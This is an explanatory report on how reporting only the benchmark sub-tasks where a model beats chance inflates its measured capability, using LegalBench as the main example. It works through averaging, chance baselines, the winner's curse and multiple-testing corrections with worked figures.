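# Cherry-picking benchmark sub-tasks: how reporting only the sub-tasks that beat chance distorts measured capability in law and other specialised fields

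## Sub-tasks, averages and what it means to beat chance

An AI benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key that researchers and developers use to score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks are suites, which bundle several tests under one name. Each test is a sub-task with its own questions, answer format and metric (scoring rule). Most readers see the aggregate score, which is the average of the sub-task scores. An author who looks at the results and averages only the sub-tasks on which a model did better than random guessing will report a higher figure than the whole suite supports.

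### A suite for law

Law has one of the larger suites. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 sub-tasks from 36 sources. Some were adapted from older datasets, and lawyers and legal scholars wrote others for the benchmark. Each sub-task has at least 50 questions.

In the hearsay sub-task, the model reads about a piece of evidence and the issue in dispute, and decides whether the evidence is hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In another sub-task, the model reads a description of a contract and decides which body of American law governs it, the Uniform Commercial Code (for movable goods) or the common law (for land and services). In a third, it sorts a name into one of five classes of trademark distinctiveness, from generic ("Car" for a line of automobiles) to fanciful (an invented word).

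Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts the suite, sorts the sub-tasks by the type of legal reasoning they require. The counts below come from Guha and colleagues, who give slightly different counts elsewhere in their paper.

| Type of reasoning | What the model has to do | Sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal question | 17 |
| Rule-recall | State a legal rule, or answer a question about it | 5 |
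| Rule-application and rule-conclusion | Explain how a rule applies to some facts; give the outcome | 12, used for both |
| Interpretation | Read a legal text, such as a contract clause, and classify it or answer a question about it | 118 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Recognise what a passage of legal argument is doing | 10 |

Interpretation accounts for 73% of the sub-tasks in LegalBench, and most of those come from two datasets. CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts, supplies 38, and MAUD, a collection of merger agreements, supplies 34. Together they make up 44% of LegalBench. The smaller categories also rely heavily on a few sources. Of the 17 issue-spotting sub-tasks, 16 use posts from one online legal-advice forum, and Guha and colleagues warn that this skews the category's average.

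### From many scores to one

The simplest way to combine 162 sub-task scores into one is to average them, which gives every sub-task the same weight, however many questions it holds. LegalBench's smallest sub-tasks have 50 questions and its largest, on privacy policies, has 10,931; the mean is 563. Suppose a model gets 90% on a sub-task of 50 questions and 60% on the one with 10,931. Its average over the two sub-tasks is 75%, but its average over all their questions is 60.1%, because the small sub-task supplies only about one question in 220. Averaging over questions would also distort the result, since the eight largest sub-tasks hold more than two fifths of all the questions in LegalBench.

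Guha and colleagues report one average per type of reasoning instead of a single figure. How those averages are weighted can change which model ranks higher, even when no results are left out. Excluding rule-application, which a law-trained grader marked by hand, the plain mean of the other five category averages is 66.3 for Anthropic's Claude-1 and 64.9 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Weighting each category by its number of sub-tasks puts GPT-3.5 ahead, 70.6 to 67.1, because it was better at interpretation, which has most of the sub-tasks.

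The word "average" can mean different things. In *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, Chalkidis (2023) ran ChatGPT on LexGLUE, an older suite of seven legal classification sub-tasks, and reported an average of 49.0. The ordinary mean of the seven scores is 52.2. The reported 49.0 matches their harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more than they do the ordinary mean.

Aggregate scores also go into other aggregate scores. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters, gives one LegalBench figure per model. Ten large models score between 76.8 and 84.3, and eight of them are within three points of one another, so a modest change in what the average includes could reorder most of them. The LegalBench figure is one of 24 that are weighted equally in an overall average. If all 162 LegalBench sub-tasks also count equally,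 each carries about 1/3,900 of the weight in the overall average, too little for anyone to tell from that average whether a given sub-task was included.

### Chance level

The chance level of a sub-task is the expected score of a system that picks among the allowed answers at random. With *k* options it is 100/*k* per cent, so it is 50% for a two-way question such as whether evidence is hearsay, and 20% for a question with five trademark classes. When the model has to write its own answer, such as the name of the case a judge should cite, there is no list to pick from and the chance level is close to zero.

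LegalBench mixes these formats. Guha and colleagues count 112 two-way sub-tasks, 35 multiple-choice ones, 8 with several classes or labels and 7 with free-text answers. A score of 45% is therefore more than double the chance level on trademarks but below it on hearsay. The chance level of an average score is the average of the sub-tasks' chance levels, so it changes when the mix of sub-tasks changes. A suite with one two-way sub-task and one free-text sub-task has a chance level of about 25%, and dropping the free-text sub-task raises it to 50%.

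Models can also score far below chance. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 3.9 on issue-spotting, where random guessing would score about 50. Guha and colleagues attributed its low scores to malformed output, such as blank spaces and random characters, which matched none of the permitted answers. Chance level is defined for a system that answers in the right form, so a score below it may reflect formatting problems more than poor legal ability.

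### When most answers are the same

Random guessing is easy to beat when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose that 80 of 100 correct answers are "no". Flipping a coin for each answer gets 50% on average, and guessing "no" at random 80% of the time gets 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always giving the most common answer, which is called the majority baseline, gets 80%. A model with 75% accuracy therefore beats both kinds of random guessing but falls short of the majority baseline.

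In real legal data, different ways of guessing can produce very different chance scores. Chalkidis reported scores for uniform guessing and for guessing weighted by how often each label occurs in the training data. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed labels and wrongly added ones. On a sub-task built from European Court of Human Rights cases, uniform guessing scored 15.0 and weighted guessing 32.9. On one about unfair terms of service, uniform guessing scored higher, at 2.9 against 1.5. ChatGPT beat both kinds of guessing on all seven sub-tasks, so the choice between them didn't affect whether it beat chance. But a weaker model that scored 25 on the human-rights sub-task would have beaten uniform guessing and fallen short of weighted guessing.

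Two metrics correct for lopsided answers. Balanced accuracy takes the share of correct responses separately for each true answer and then averages those shares, so that the rare answer counts as much as the common one. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between model and answer key with the agreement that would arise by accident:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model and the answer key agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if the model gave each answer as often as it did, but without regard to the question. Kappa is 0 when p_o equals p_e and 1 when the model is always right.

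On the same 100 questions, model A gets 10 of the 20 "yes" questions right and 72 of the 80 "no" questions. Its accuracy is 82%. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of 50% and 90%, which is 70%. It answers "yes" 18 times and "no" 82 times, so p_e is 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.692, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.42. Model B gets 15 of the 20 "yes" questions right and 60 of the 80 "no" questions.

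| System | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (expected) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "no" | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Model A | 82% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | 0.39 |

Model B's accuracy is below the majority baseline, yet it clearly distinguishes "yes" from "no" and has the highest balanced accuracy of the four. Keeping every sub-task with accuracy above 50% would keep the system that always answers "no", while requiring accuracy above the majority baseline would exclude model B. So "we kept the sub-tasks that beat chance" is incomplete unless the author names the baseline and the metric. Kappa only partly solves this problem, because p_e depends on the mix of answers, so kappas are hard to compare across sub-tasks with different mixes.

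Guha and colleagues score LegalBench's classification sub-tasks with balanced accuracy because in many of them one answer is much more common than the others. A system that always gives the same answer then gets 50% on any two-way sub-task. Incite-Base, a small open model, gave the same answer to every question within each of nine issue-spotting sub-tasks, and its average for the category was 50.1. Other sub-tasks use different metrics. Extracting the names of the parties to a lawsuit uses an F1 score, and a calculation of tax owed counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true amount. A LegalBench average therefore combines different kinds of scores with different chance levels.

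### Suites where random behaviour earns points

Some suites test agents, AI systems that carry out a task step by step, for example by operating a web browser. The chance level of such a suite is hard to calculate because the scoring often rewards several things at once. Evaluators can instead run an agent that acts at random and measure its score.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how a random agent scores on ten psychology experiments completed in a browser. The agent presses a random valid key on every trial. Over ten runs of each experiment, it averaged 31.3 points out of 100, ranging from 23.9 on a memory test to 40.9 on a set of repeated two-player games. Much of this is credit for finishing, which the agent always does because it keeps pressing keys. Finishing counts for 15% of the score on eight of the experiments and about 23% on the other two. The rest of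 the agent's points come from accuracy and from statistical tests for human-like patterns of behaviour, a few of which random key-presses pass by luck.

A score of 40 is much less impressive than it looks when a random agent scores 31. The random agent's score also differs between sub-tasks. In a foraging experiment it was 32.6, and all four models in the main comparison scored lower because they almost never left a patch to look for a better one.

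CogArena also shows how much an average can depend on which sessions it includes. Alibaba's Qwen3 model averaged 26.4 over all 100 of its sessions, below the random agent, but 48.3 over the 41 sessions that yielded enough data to test its behaviour properly. Fernandez and colleagues publish both figures and rank models by the all-session average. They also count a sub-task as 0 if it returns no scores, because leaving it out would reward a model for abandoning what it does badly.

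### What counts as cherry-picking

In this report, cherry-picking means choosing which sub-tasks to report based on their results. For example, someone might run a model on all 162 LegalBench sub-tasks, discard those where it scored 50% or less, and publish the mean of the rest. It is still cherry-picking if they sincerely believe the discarded sub-tasks were too hard to be informative, rather than wanting a better number. The average rises either way, and the next section calculates by how much.

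A predefined subset is a part of a suite that someone fixed before seeing the reported model's results. For example, a contract-review company might decide in advance to test only on the 38 CUAD sub-tasks. Its score would cover only a narrow slice of legal work, but the model's results would not have influenced which sub-tasks were included. The published table alone may not show whether the author chose the sub-tasks before or after the run, so the date of the choice and the stated rule matter a great deal in judging how legal papers choose their sub-tasks.

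Choosing the best prompt is a different kind of selection, in which an author tries several wordings of the instructions on the same questions and reports the highest score. Chalkidis tried three templates on the human-rights sub-task and got 62.8, 64.0 and 63.8, a spread of little more than a point, though other models and sub-tasks may be more sensitive. Developers can similarly test several variants of a model and publish the top result. Both practices can overstate a model's ability, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. But neither removes the sub-tasks that the model cannot do from the average, so the remedies differ. Authors who report the best of several attempts should compare it with the best of several random guessers, called the maximum random baseline. If they have dropped sub-tasks, they should put them back or at least list them.

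Gavin Leech and co-authors call this practice "subset hacking" in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), a catalogue of bad practices that fall short of outright fraud. They place it under cherry-picking, alongside choosing a favourable benchmark.

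## How dropping low-scoring sub-tasks raises the average

Removing below-average values from a list raises its average. Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, illustrate this with three workers who earn $20.60, $18.72 and $10.50 an hour, an average of $16.61. If the lowest-paid worker loses their job, the average among those still working rises to $19.66, though nobody has had a raise. Economists call this a composition effect. Howard and colleagues attribute 5.3 points of a 7-point jump in US wage growth in early 2020 to it, because the workers who lost their jobs in the pandemic were mostly low-paid.

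Dropping a model's lowest-scoring sub-tasks raises its average score. Benchmark scores are also partly luck. A model that guesses at random on 100 two-choice questions will sometimes get 54 right and sometimes 46. Keeping the sub-tasks where it got 54 and dropping those where it got 46 selects for good luck. This inflates the average in a second way, known as the winner's curse.

### Separating the two effects

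Let *p* be a model's true score on a sub-task, meaning the score it would average over an endless supply of similar questions. The score it actually gets is *p* + *e*, where *e* is luck. Over many repeats of the test, *e* averages zero. If the author keeps only some sub-tasks, the reported average exceeds the true average of the whole suite by

(mean *p* of kept sub-tasks − mean *p* of all sub-tasks) + mean *e* of kept sub-tasks

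The part in brackets is the composition effect, and the last term is the winner's curse. The composition effect also equals the share of sub-tasks dropped multiplied by the gap in true score between the kept and dropped sub-tasks. So it is large when the author drops many sub-tasks, or when the model is much worse at the dropped ones.

A subset chosen before anyone sees the scores can be easier or harder than the full suite, but it has no winner's curse, because the choice can't depend on which scores were lucky. The winner's curse arises when evaluators use the same results to choose the sub-tasks and to calculate the reported score. Statisticians call this "double dipping", and Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace worries about it back to the 1940s. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list it as "circular analysis" in *Ten common statistical mistakes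 to watch out for*. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that selected winners in economics, machine learning and medicine often do worse in later experiments for this reason.

### A model that only guesses

How large the winner's curse is on one sub-task depends on how noisy the score is and where the cut-off lies. With enough questions, a score *X* roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If an author keeps the score only when it is above a cut-off *c*, the expected value of a kept score is

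E[X | X > c] = μ + σλ((c − μ)/σ), where λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here μ is the model's true score on the sub-task, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from μ by luck. *z* = (c − μ)/σ is the distance from the true score up to the cut-off, in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve's area to the left of *z*, so 1 − Φ(z) is the probability that the score is above the cut-off. The winner's curse on the sub-task is σλ.

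Suppose a model guesses at random on 162 sub-tasks, the number in LegalBench, each with 100 two-choice questions. Its true score on each sub-task is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points. The author drops every score of 50 or below. Scores are whole numbers, so the lowest score kept is 51, and the normal approximation is most accurate with a cut-off halfway between, at 50.5. That gives *z* = 0.1 and λ = 0.397/0.460 = 0.863, so the kept scores average 50 + 5 × 0.863, or 54.3. The exact binomial probabilities give the same figure.

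The author keeps about 46% of the sub-tasks. The share is below half because the model scores exactly 50% on about 8% of all sub-tasks. The author can therefore report an average of 54.3% over some 75 legal sub-tasks for a model that knows no law. The whole 4.3-point excess over chance is winner's curse, with no composition effect, because the model is no better at the kept sub-tasks than at the dropped ones.

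A more careful author might keep only the sub-tasks where the score is significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level. With 100 questions, that means at least 59 correct, which a guesser manages 4.4% of the time. About 7 of the 162 sub-tasks pass, and they average 60.6%. This filter removes most of the guessed sub-tasks, but the average of those left is higher than before because only very lucky scores can pass (the next section covers significance tests over many sub-tasks). Geneticists have the same problem when they search the genome for variants linked to a disease. According to *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, the overestimate is most prominent when a study has little chance of detecting a real effect (weak power) and the threshold is extreme.

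### A model that can do part of the suite

Few models guess on every sub-task, so a mixed case is more realistic. Suppose a model has a true score of 75% on 102 of the 162 sub-tasks and guesses on the other 60. Each sub-task again has 100 two-way questions. The average across all 162 is (102 × 75 + 60 × 50)/162, or 65.7%.

Now the author drops every score of 50% or below. Nearly all of the 102 sub-tasks that the model can do remain, because 50% is more than five standard deviations below 75%. For the same reason, λ is almost zero for them, so the selection hardly inflates their scores. Of the 60 guessed sub-tasks, about 28 remain by luck, with an average of 54.3%. The reported average is about 70.6%.

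The true average of the roughly 130 sub-tasks kept is 69.7%. Of the 4.9-point rise, about 3.93 points come from the composition effect and 0.92 from the winner's curse. The winner's curse is much smaller here than in the first example because the lucky sub-tasks make up only about a fifth of those kept.

Requiring 59 or more correct answers reduces the winner's curse further, to about 0.3 points, because fewer than three guessed sub-tasks pass. But the composition effect grows to 8.6 points and the reported average rises to 74.6%. A stricter filter more reliably selects the sub-tasks the model can do, so the average moves further from the model's performance on the whole suite.

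The effect also depends on how the model fails. If the model in this example gave the same answer to every question within each of its 60 weak sub-tasks, instead of guessing at random, its balanced accuracy on them would be exactly 50% and the author would drop them all. The reported average would be 75%, 9.3 points above the full average, and the entire rise would be a composition effect.

These examples use an artificial model with only two levels of ability. Real scores are more spread out, and a later section does the calculation on real legal results. The split into two effects doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the choice of 75% and 50%, but the size of each effect does.

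### Longer sub-tasks and fresh questions

Luck affects scores less as the number of questions grows. On a two-way sub-task, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 7.1 points with 50 questions, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The table repeats the mixed example with sub-tasks of different lengths, starting from LegalBench's minimum of 50 questions.

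| Questions per sub-task | Guessed sub-tasks kept, of 60 | Composition effect (points) | Winner's curse (points) | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 71.1% |
| 100 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 70.6% |
| 1,000 | 29.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 69.7% |
| 10,000 | 29.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 69.4% |

As sub-tasks get longer, the winner's curse almost disappears, but the composition effect settles at about 3.6 points. It falls slightly at first only because exact scores of 50 become rarer, so the author drops fewer of the guessed sub-tasks. About half of the guessed sub-tasks score below the cut-off however long they are, and dropping them raises the average.

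Balanced accuracy is noisier when the correct answers are unevenly split. If 20 of 100 correct answers are "yes" and 80 are "no", half of a guesser's balanced accuracy depends on 20 questions, and the standard deviation of the score is 6.25 points, compared with 5 for an even split. A LegalBench sub-task with uneven answers is therefore as noisy as a shorter one with an even split.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on real benchmark leaderboards, where the top model probably had good luck. Leaderboards select among models instead of sub-tasks, but the mechanism is the same. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest overstatements, 3.86 and 3.07 points, are on benchmarks with only 50 questions.

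The overstatement depends on how close the models' scores are, as well as on the benchmark's length. Two of the benchmarks test customer-service agents on 114 questions each. Xu and colleagues put the overstatement at 2.2 points for the one on retail, where five of the seven models were too close to separate, and at 0.2 points for the one on telecoms, where the leader was clearly ahead. Similarly, when a model's true score on a sub-task is far above the cut-off, luck has little effect on whether the sub-task is kept.

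In a simulation, Neufeld and colleagues picked the highest of several noisy measurements and built the usual 90% confidence interval around it, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The interval contained the true value 89% of the time when the candidates' true values differed widely, but less than 1% of the time when they were all the same.

Retesting the selected sub-tasks with new questions removes the winner's curse, because luck on those questions did not affect the selection. Without new questions, an author can use half of each sub-task's questions to decide whether to keep it and the other half to score it. Xu and colleagues checked their estimates in a similar way, by ranking models on one half of each benchmark and scoring them again on the other. The top model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. Some of that gap comes from the halving itself,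 because scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on the whole.

Retesting the surviving sub-tasks on new data does not remove the composition effect. The pure guesser would fall from 54.3% to 50% on its 75 surviving sub-tasks, which would show that it was guessing. The mixed model would fall only from 70.6% to 69.7%, and its author could correctly say that the result had held up. But the score would still be 3.9 points above the average for the full suite. Correcting this gap requires restoring the dropped sub-tasks, or at least reporting their scores.

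### What happens to comparisons

Selection distorts results more when a selected score is compared with another model's full score. Suppose two identical models both have a true score of 75% on the same 102 sub-tasks and guess on the other 60. If one developer reports only the sub-tasks above 50% and the other reports all 162, the first model scores 70.6% and the second 65.7%, a 4.9-point lead for a model that is no better. Selection can also reverse a ranking. A rival that scored 69% on every sub-task would be 3.3 points better than the first model over the whole suite but would appear 1.6 points worse.

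Scoring both models on the same selected sub-tasks can make the comparison worse, even though it seems fairer. Suppose the second model has the same profile as the first, except that it guesses on 60 sub-tasks that the first can do. Both average 65.7% over the suite. On the sub-tasks selected for the first model, the first gets 70.6% and the second about 63.4%, because the selection kept the second model's weak sub-tasks and dropped many of its strong ones. If the second developer made the selection, the result would be reversed.

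Reporting only selected scores can also hide progress. Suppose a new version of the mixed model still scores 75% on its 102 good sub-tasks but improves from 50% to 55% on the other 60. Its full average rises from 65.7% to 67.6%. But about 49 of the 60 weak sub-tasks now clear the cut-off, up from 28, and including more of these low scores reduces the selected average from 70.6% to 69.0%. A developer who applied the same rule to both versions would therefore report a lower score for the improved one.

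*The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) points out that wage statistics behave in the same way when low-paid workers find jobs again. It corrects for this by comparing the same people at both dates. In the second quarter of 2020, official US median weekly earnings were up 10.4% on a year earlier, but growth among people who had worked full-time throughout was almost 8 percentage points lower. The equivalent for benchmarks is to compare models on a list of sub-tasks chosen without regard to either model's results.

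Sometimes a score is missing for a reason unrelated to ability, such as the cost of running the model. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, warn that ignoring the affected sub-tasks can bias a comparison, and they propose filling the gaps with rankings. If model A beat model B on a sub-task and nobody tested model C, their method gives equal weight to the three places where C could have come. This is reasonable when the missing score is unrelated to C's ability. But if C's developer dropped the sub-task because C did no better than chance, C probably came last or close to it, and the method would give it too much credit.

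### "On the sub-tasks where it beats chance"

An author might defend the selected figure as a conditional statement. "The model scores 70.6% on the sub-tasks where it beats chance" is true, and because the condition is stated, readers don't have to take it as a claim about the whole suite.

Statisticians accept that researchers often choose their questions after looking at the data, and they have methods for answering such questions properly. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, give the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities but test only those whose measured values are more than one standard deviation from zero. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate then raises a false alarm for 16% of the tested quantities that are really zero. The scientists can still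 choose what to test this way, but they need a stricter test.

By that principle, if the author wants to know how good the model is at the selected sub-tasks, the right answer is 69.7%, not 70.6%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is about tuning prompts, distinguishes retrospective questions about what looked best on the questions already used from operational questions about what performance to expect on fresh data after following the same procedure. The 70.6% figure answers a retrospective question, but most people who read benchmark scores have an operational one in mind.

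A more basic problem remains after correcting the number, because any model's average over the sub-tasks where it beat chance will be above chance. The pure guesser's developer could truthfully say that it scores 54.3% on the sub-tasks where it beats chance. An above-chance average on selected sub-tasks is therefore no evidence of ability. The number of sub-tasks where the model beat chance, and by how much, could be evidence when compared with what guessing would produce.

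The conditional statement is most useful to someone who will use the model only for the selected kinds of work. A law firm could give the model those sub-tasks and leave the rest to its lawyers. To do this, the firm needs the list of selected sub-tasks and their individual scores, preferably from a fresh test. Even then, the model in the example would be guessing on about 28 of the 130 sub-tasks the firm gave it. An average of 69.7% would hide this, but separate sub-task scores from a fresh test would reveal most of the guessing.

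The statement does not support a claim about law as a whole. A lawyer with a new kind of problem can't look up whether it is one "where the model beats chance", because finding that out requires testing the model and checking its answers. The lawyer's best guide is therefore the average over a representative set of legal work, including the parts where the model fails. The full LegalBench average is an imperfect version of this because so many of its tasks test interpretation, but at least the tasks were not chosen based on the model's scores.

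If the author reports that 32 of the 162 sub-tasks were at or below 50%, a reader can work out that the full average lies between 56.7% (if the model scored zero on all 32) and 66.5% (if it scored 50% on all of them), well below the selected score of 70.6%. If the author doesn't say how many sub-tasks they dropped, the reader can't use the selected score to set a useful lower limit on the full average.

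## Testing whether a selected score really beats chance

To test whether a score beats chance, researchers usually calculate its p-value, the probability that a random guesser would score at least as high. By convention, a p-value of 5% or less counts as significant. The calculation assumes that nobody picked the score for being high, so the p-value is far too low for selected sub-tasks. The pure guesser in the previous section averaged 54.3% on about 75 selected sub-tasks of 100 two-way questions each. An average over 7,500 guessed questions has a standard deviation of 0.58 points, so an ordinary test would place the guesser about 7.5 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

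Several methods allow for the selection. Most of them work only if the reader knows how many sub-tasks the author tried.

### The best of several guessers

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, introduced the maximum random baseline for authors who report the best of several prompts. It is the expected best score among an equal number of random guessers. For a test with *n* questions and *t* attempts, the calculation has four steps:

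1. The number of questions a guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets *k* or fewer right.
2. The probability that all *t* guessers get *k* or fewer right is F(k)^t.
3. The probability that the best guesser gets exactly *k* right is therefore F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t.
4. Multiply each possible *k* by this probability, add up the results and divide by *n*.

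With 100 two-way questions and 10 attempts, the random-guessing baseline for the best score is 57.5% instead of 50%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 attempts to reach the same figure, because random scores vary less on longer tests. The p-value for a best score of *k* is the probability that the best of *t* guessers gets at least *k* right, which is 1 − F(k − 1)^t, where F(k − 1) is the probability that a single guesser gets at most k − 1 right. A score of 59 out of 100 therefore has a p-value of 4.4% if it was the only attempt and 36% if it was the best of ten.

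Yauney and Mimno tested six language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a general-purpose suite. They compressed the models to make the setting harder. Each prompt contained one, two or four worked examples, which made 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. For nearly all of these, they tried 200 prompts and kept the best score. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those (22%) it failed to beat the maximum random baseline. Four of the 16 tasks produced 44 of the 56 failures. Without compression, 16% of the best scores that beat ordinary chance failed to beat the maximum random baseline.

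These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the 22% is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. That share depends on how close the scores are to chance and on how many attempts the author made. When Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to other researchers' published results, 3% to 10% of the scores that beat ordinary chance fell short of the baseline.

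The method needs two changes before it can be used on sub-tasks. Different prompts are tested on the same questions, but sub-tasks differ in length and number of options, so each sub-task needs its own F, and step 2 must multiply these different probabilities together. A guesser's best score across 162 sub-tasks of 100 two-option questions will average 63.3%. If a paper reports only its best sub-task, that score should be compared with this average.

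An author who averages every sub-task score above a cut-off needs a different baseline, which a simulation can supply. The simulation runs a random guesser on the whole suite, applies the author's rule to its scores, averages the scores that remain, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the rule is to keep scores above 50%, the guesser's selected average exceeds 55% in only about 2% of repeats. The mixed model from the previous section, which could do 102 sub-tasks and guessed on 60, passes easily because its selected average was 70.6%.

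Passing the test shows that the model can do something, but the 70.6% is still distorted by the winner's curse and the composition effect. To run the test, a reader needs the selection rule, the number of attempts, and the length and format of every sub-task tried. Authors often leave out the number of attempts. Yauney and Mimno randomly sampled 20 papers from a 2023 conference and found three whose authors said they reported the best result from several prompts. Only one of those three papers included the number of times the test questions had been used.

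### Testing every sub-task separately

An author can test each sub-task instead of the average and claim only those that pass. As the previous section showed, a guesser taking 162 sub-tasks of 100 two-choice questions will pass about seven at the usual bar of 59 correct, and is almost certain (99.9%) to pass at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 162 tests, each sub-task needs a p-value of 0.031% or less. A guesser gets 67 or more out of 100 with probability 0.044%, which is above that limit, and 68 or more with probability 0.020%. The passing score therefore rises from 59 to 68. On a sub-task with 50 questions, the smallest size in LegalBench, the passing score is 38, or 76%. With these passing scores, the chance of any false pass in the whole suite is at most 5%, whether or not results on different sub-tasks are related.

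Researchers who decode brain signals make the same adjustment. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a study of patients with spinal cord injuries, raised the threshold for beating chance on 300 two-way trials from 167 correct to 175 to account for 14 tests.

The drawback is that a model with real but modest ability often fails. A model with a true score of 60% reaches the threshold of 59 about 62% of the time, but the threshold of 68 only about 6% of the time. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/162, the next with 5%/161 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict again and limits the expected share of false passes among the sub-tasks that pass. The gains over Bonferroni can be small. In simulations with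 right-or-wrong scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Bonferroni detected a real effect 21% of the time, Holm 22% and Benjamini–Hochberg 26%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions of a model comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice suite covering 14 subjects. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests gave at least one false difference 19% of the time, and Bonferroni reduced this to 4%.

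The correction has to use the number of sub-tasks tried, not the number reported. Suppose an author runs all 162 and reports the seven on which the model scored 59 or more, without mentioning the others. A reader who corrects for seven tests will require a score of at least 63, but a model guessing at random on all 162 will reach that score at least once 62% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction makes false claims about individual sub-tasks less likely but, like any stricter filter, increases the composition effect. About 97 of the mixed model's sub-tasks would clear the bar of 68, and their average would be about 75.4%, compared with 65.7% for the full suite. A small winner's curse also remains, because bad luck keeps a few of the model's good sub-tasks below the bar.

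Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars, which rely on the bell curve, are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 50 questions on a test right, the usual error bar has zero width, which implies that the model's true score is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 93% to 100%. They also argue that a large suite's total size doesn't justify using the bell curve, because questions from different sub-tasks aren't interchangeable and evaluators should treat each sub-task separately.

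The bars of 59 and 68 come from exact binomial probabilities and avoid this problem, but they apply only to plain accuracy. For the many LegalBench sub-tasks scored with balanced accuracy, an evaluator can simulate random guessers on the actual answer key and set the bar from their scores.

### Counting the sub-tasks where the ability is real

A reader may care more about how many sub-tasks reflect real ability than about which ones pass. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method from medical and genetic statistics to count the datasets on which one language-processing algorithm really outperforms another. The method also works for counting the sub-tasks on which a model beats chance, if each p-value comes from a test against guessing.

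The method tests whether at least one sub-task shows a real effect, then at least two, and so on. To test for at least *u*, it sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest p-values, since those could all come from real effects, and checks the remaining *N* − *u* + 1 for evidence of another. The Bonferroni version of this check multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining. Fisher's version multiplies the sum of the logarithms of the remaining p-values by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2(*N* − *u* + 1) degrees of freedom. The estimated number of sub-tasks with real effects is the last *u* before the combined p-value rises above 5%.

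Take a model that scores 72, 66, 61, 58 and 49 on five sub-tasks of 100 two-way questions.

| Score | p-value | Claim tested | Combined p-value, Bonferroni | Combined p-value, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.000006 | At least 1 real | 0.00003 | below 0.0001 |
| 66 | 0.0009 | At least 2 real | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 61 | 0.018 | At least 3 real | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| 58 | 0.067 | At least 4 real | 0.13 | 0.17 |
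| 49 | 0.62 | All 5 real | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The Bonferroni version counts two real effects and Fisher's counts three. Fisher's is more sensitive because several fairly low p-values can together provide strong evidence, but it assumes that luck on one sub-task is unrelated to luck on another. It also doesn't show which three are real, whereas the sub-tasks that the Bonferroni version counts always pass Holm's procedure as well.

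Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real effects, 1,000 times. Counting the p-values below 5% gave too high a number in 96% of runs, compared with 2% for Fisher's version and 0.1% for Bonferroni's. When some of the datasets' results were correlated, Fisher's version overcounted in 23% of runs and Bonferroni's in just under 5%. The Bonferroni version is safer for LegalBench, because many LegalBench sub-tasks share a source, such as the 38 built from one collection of contracts.

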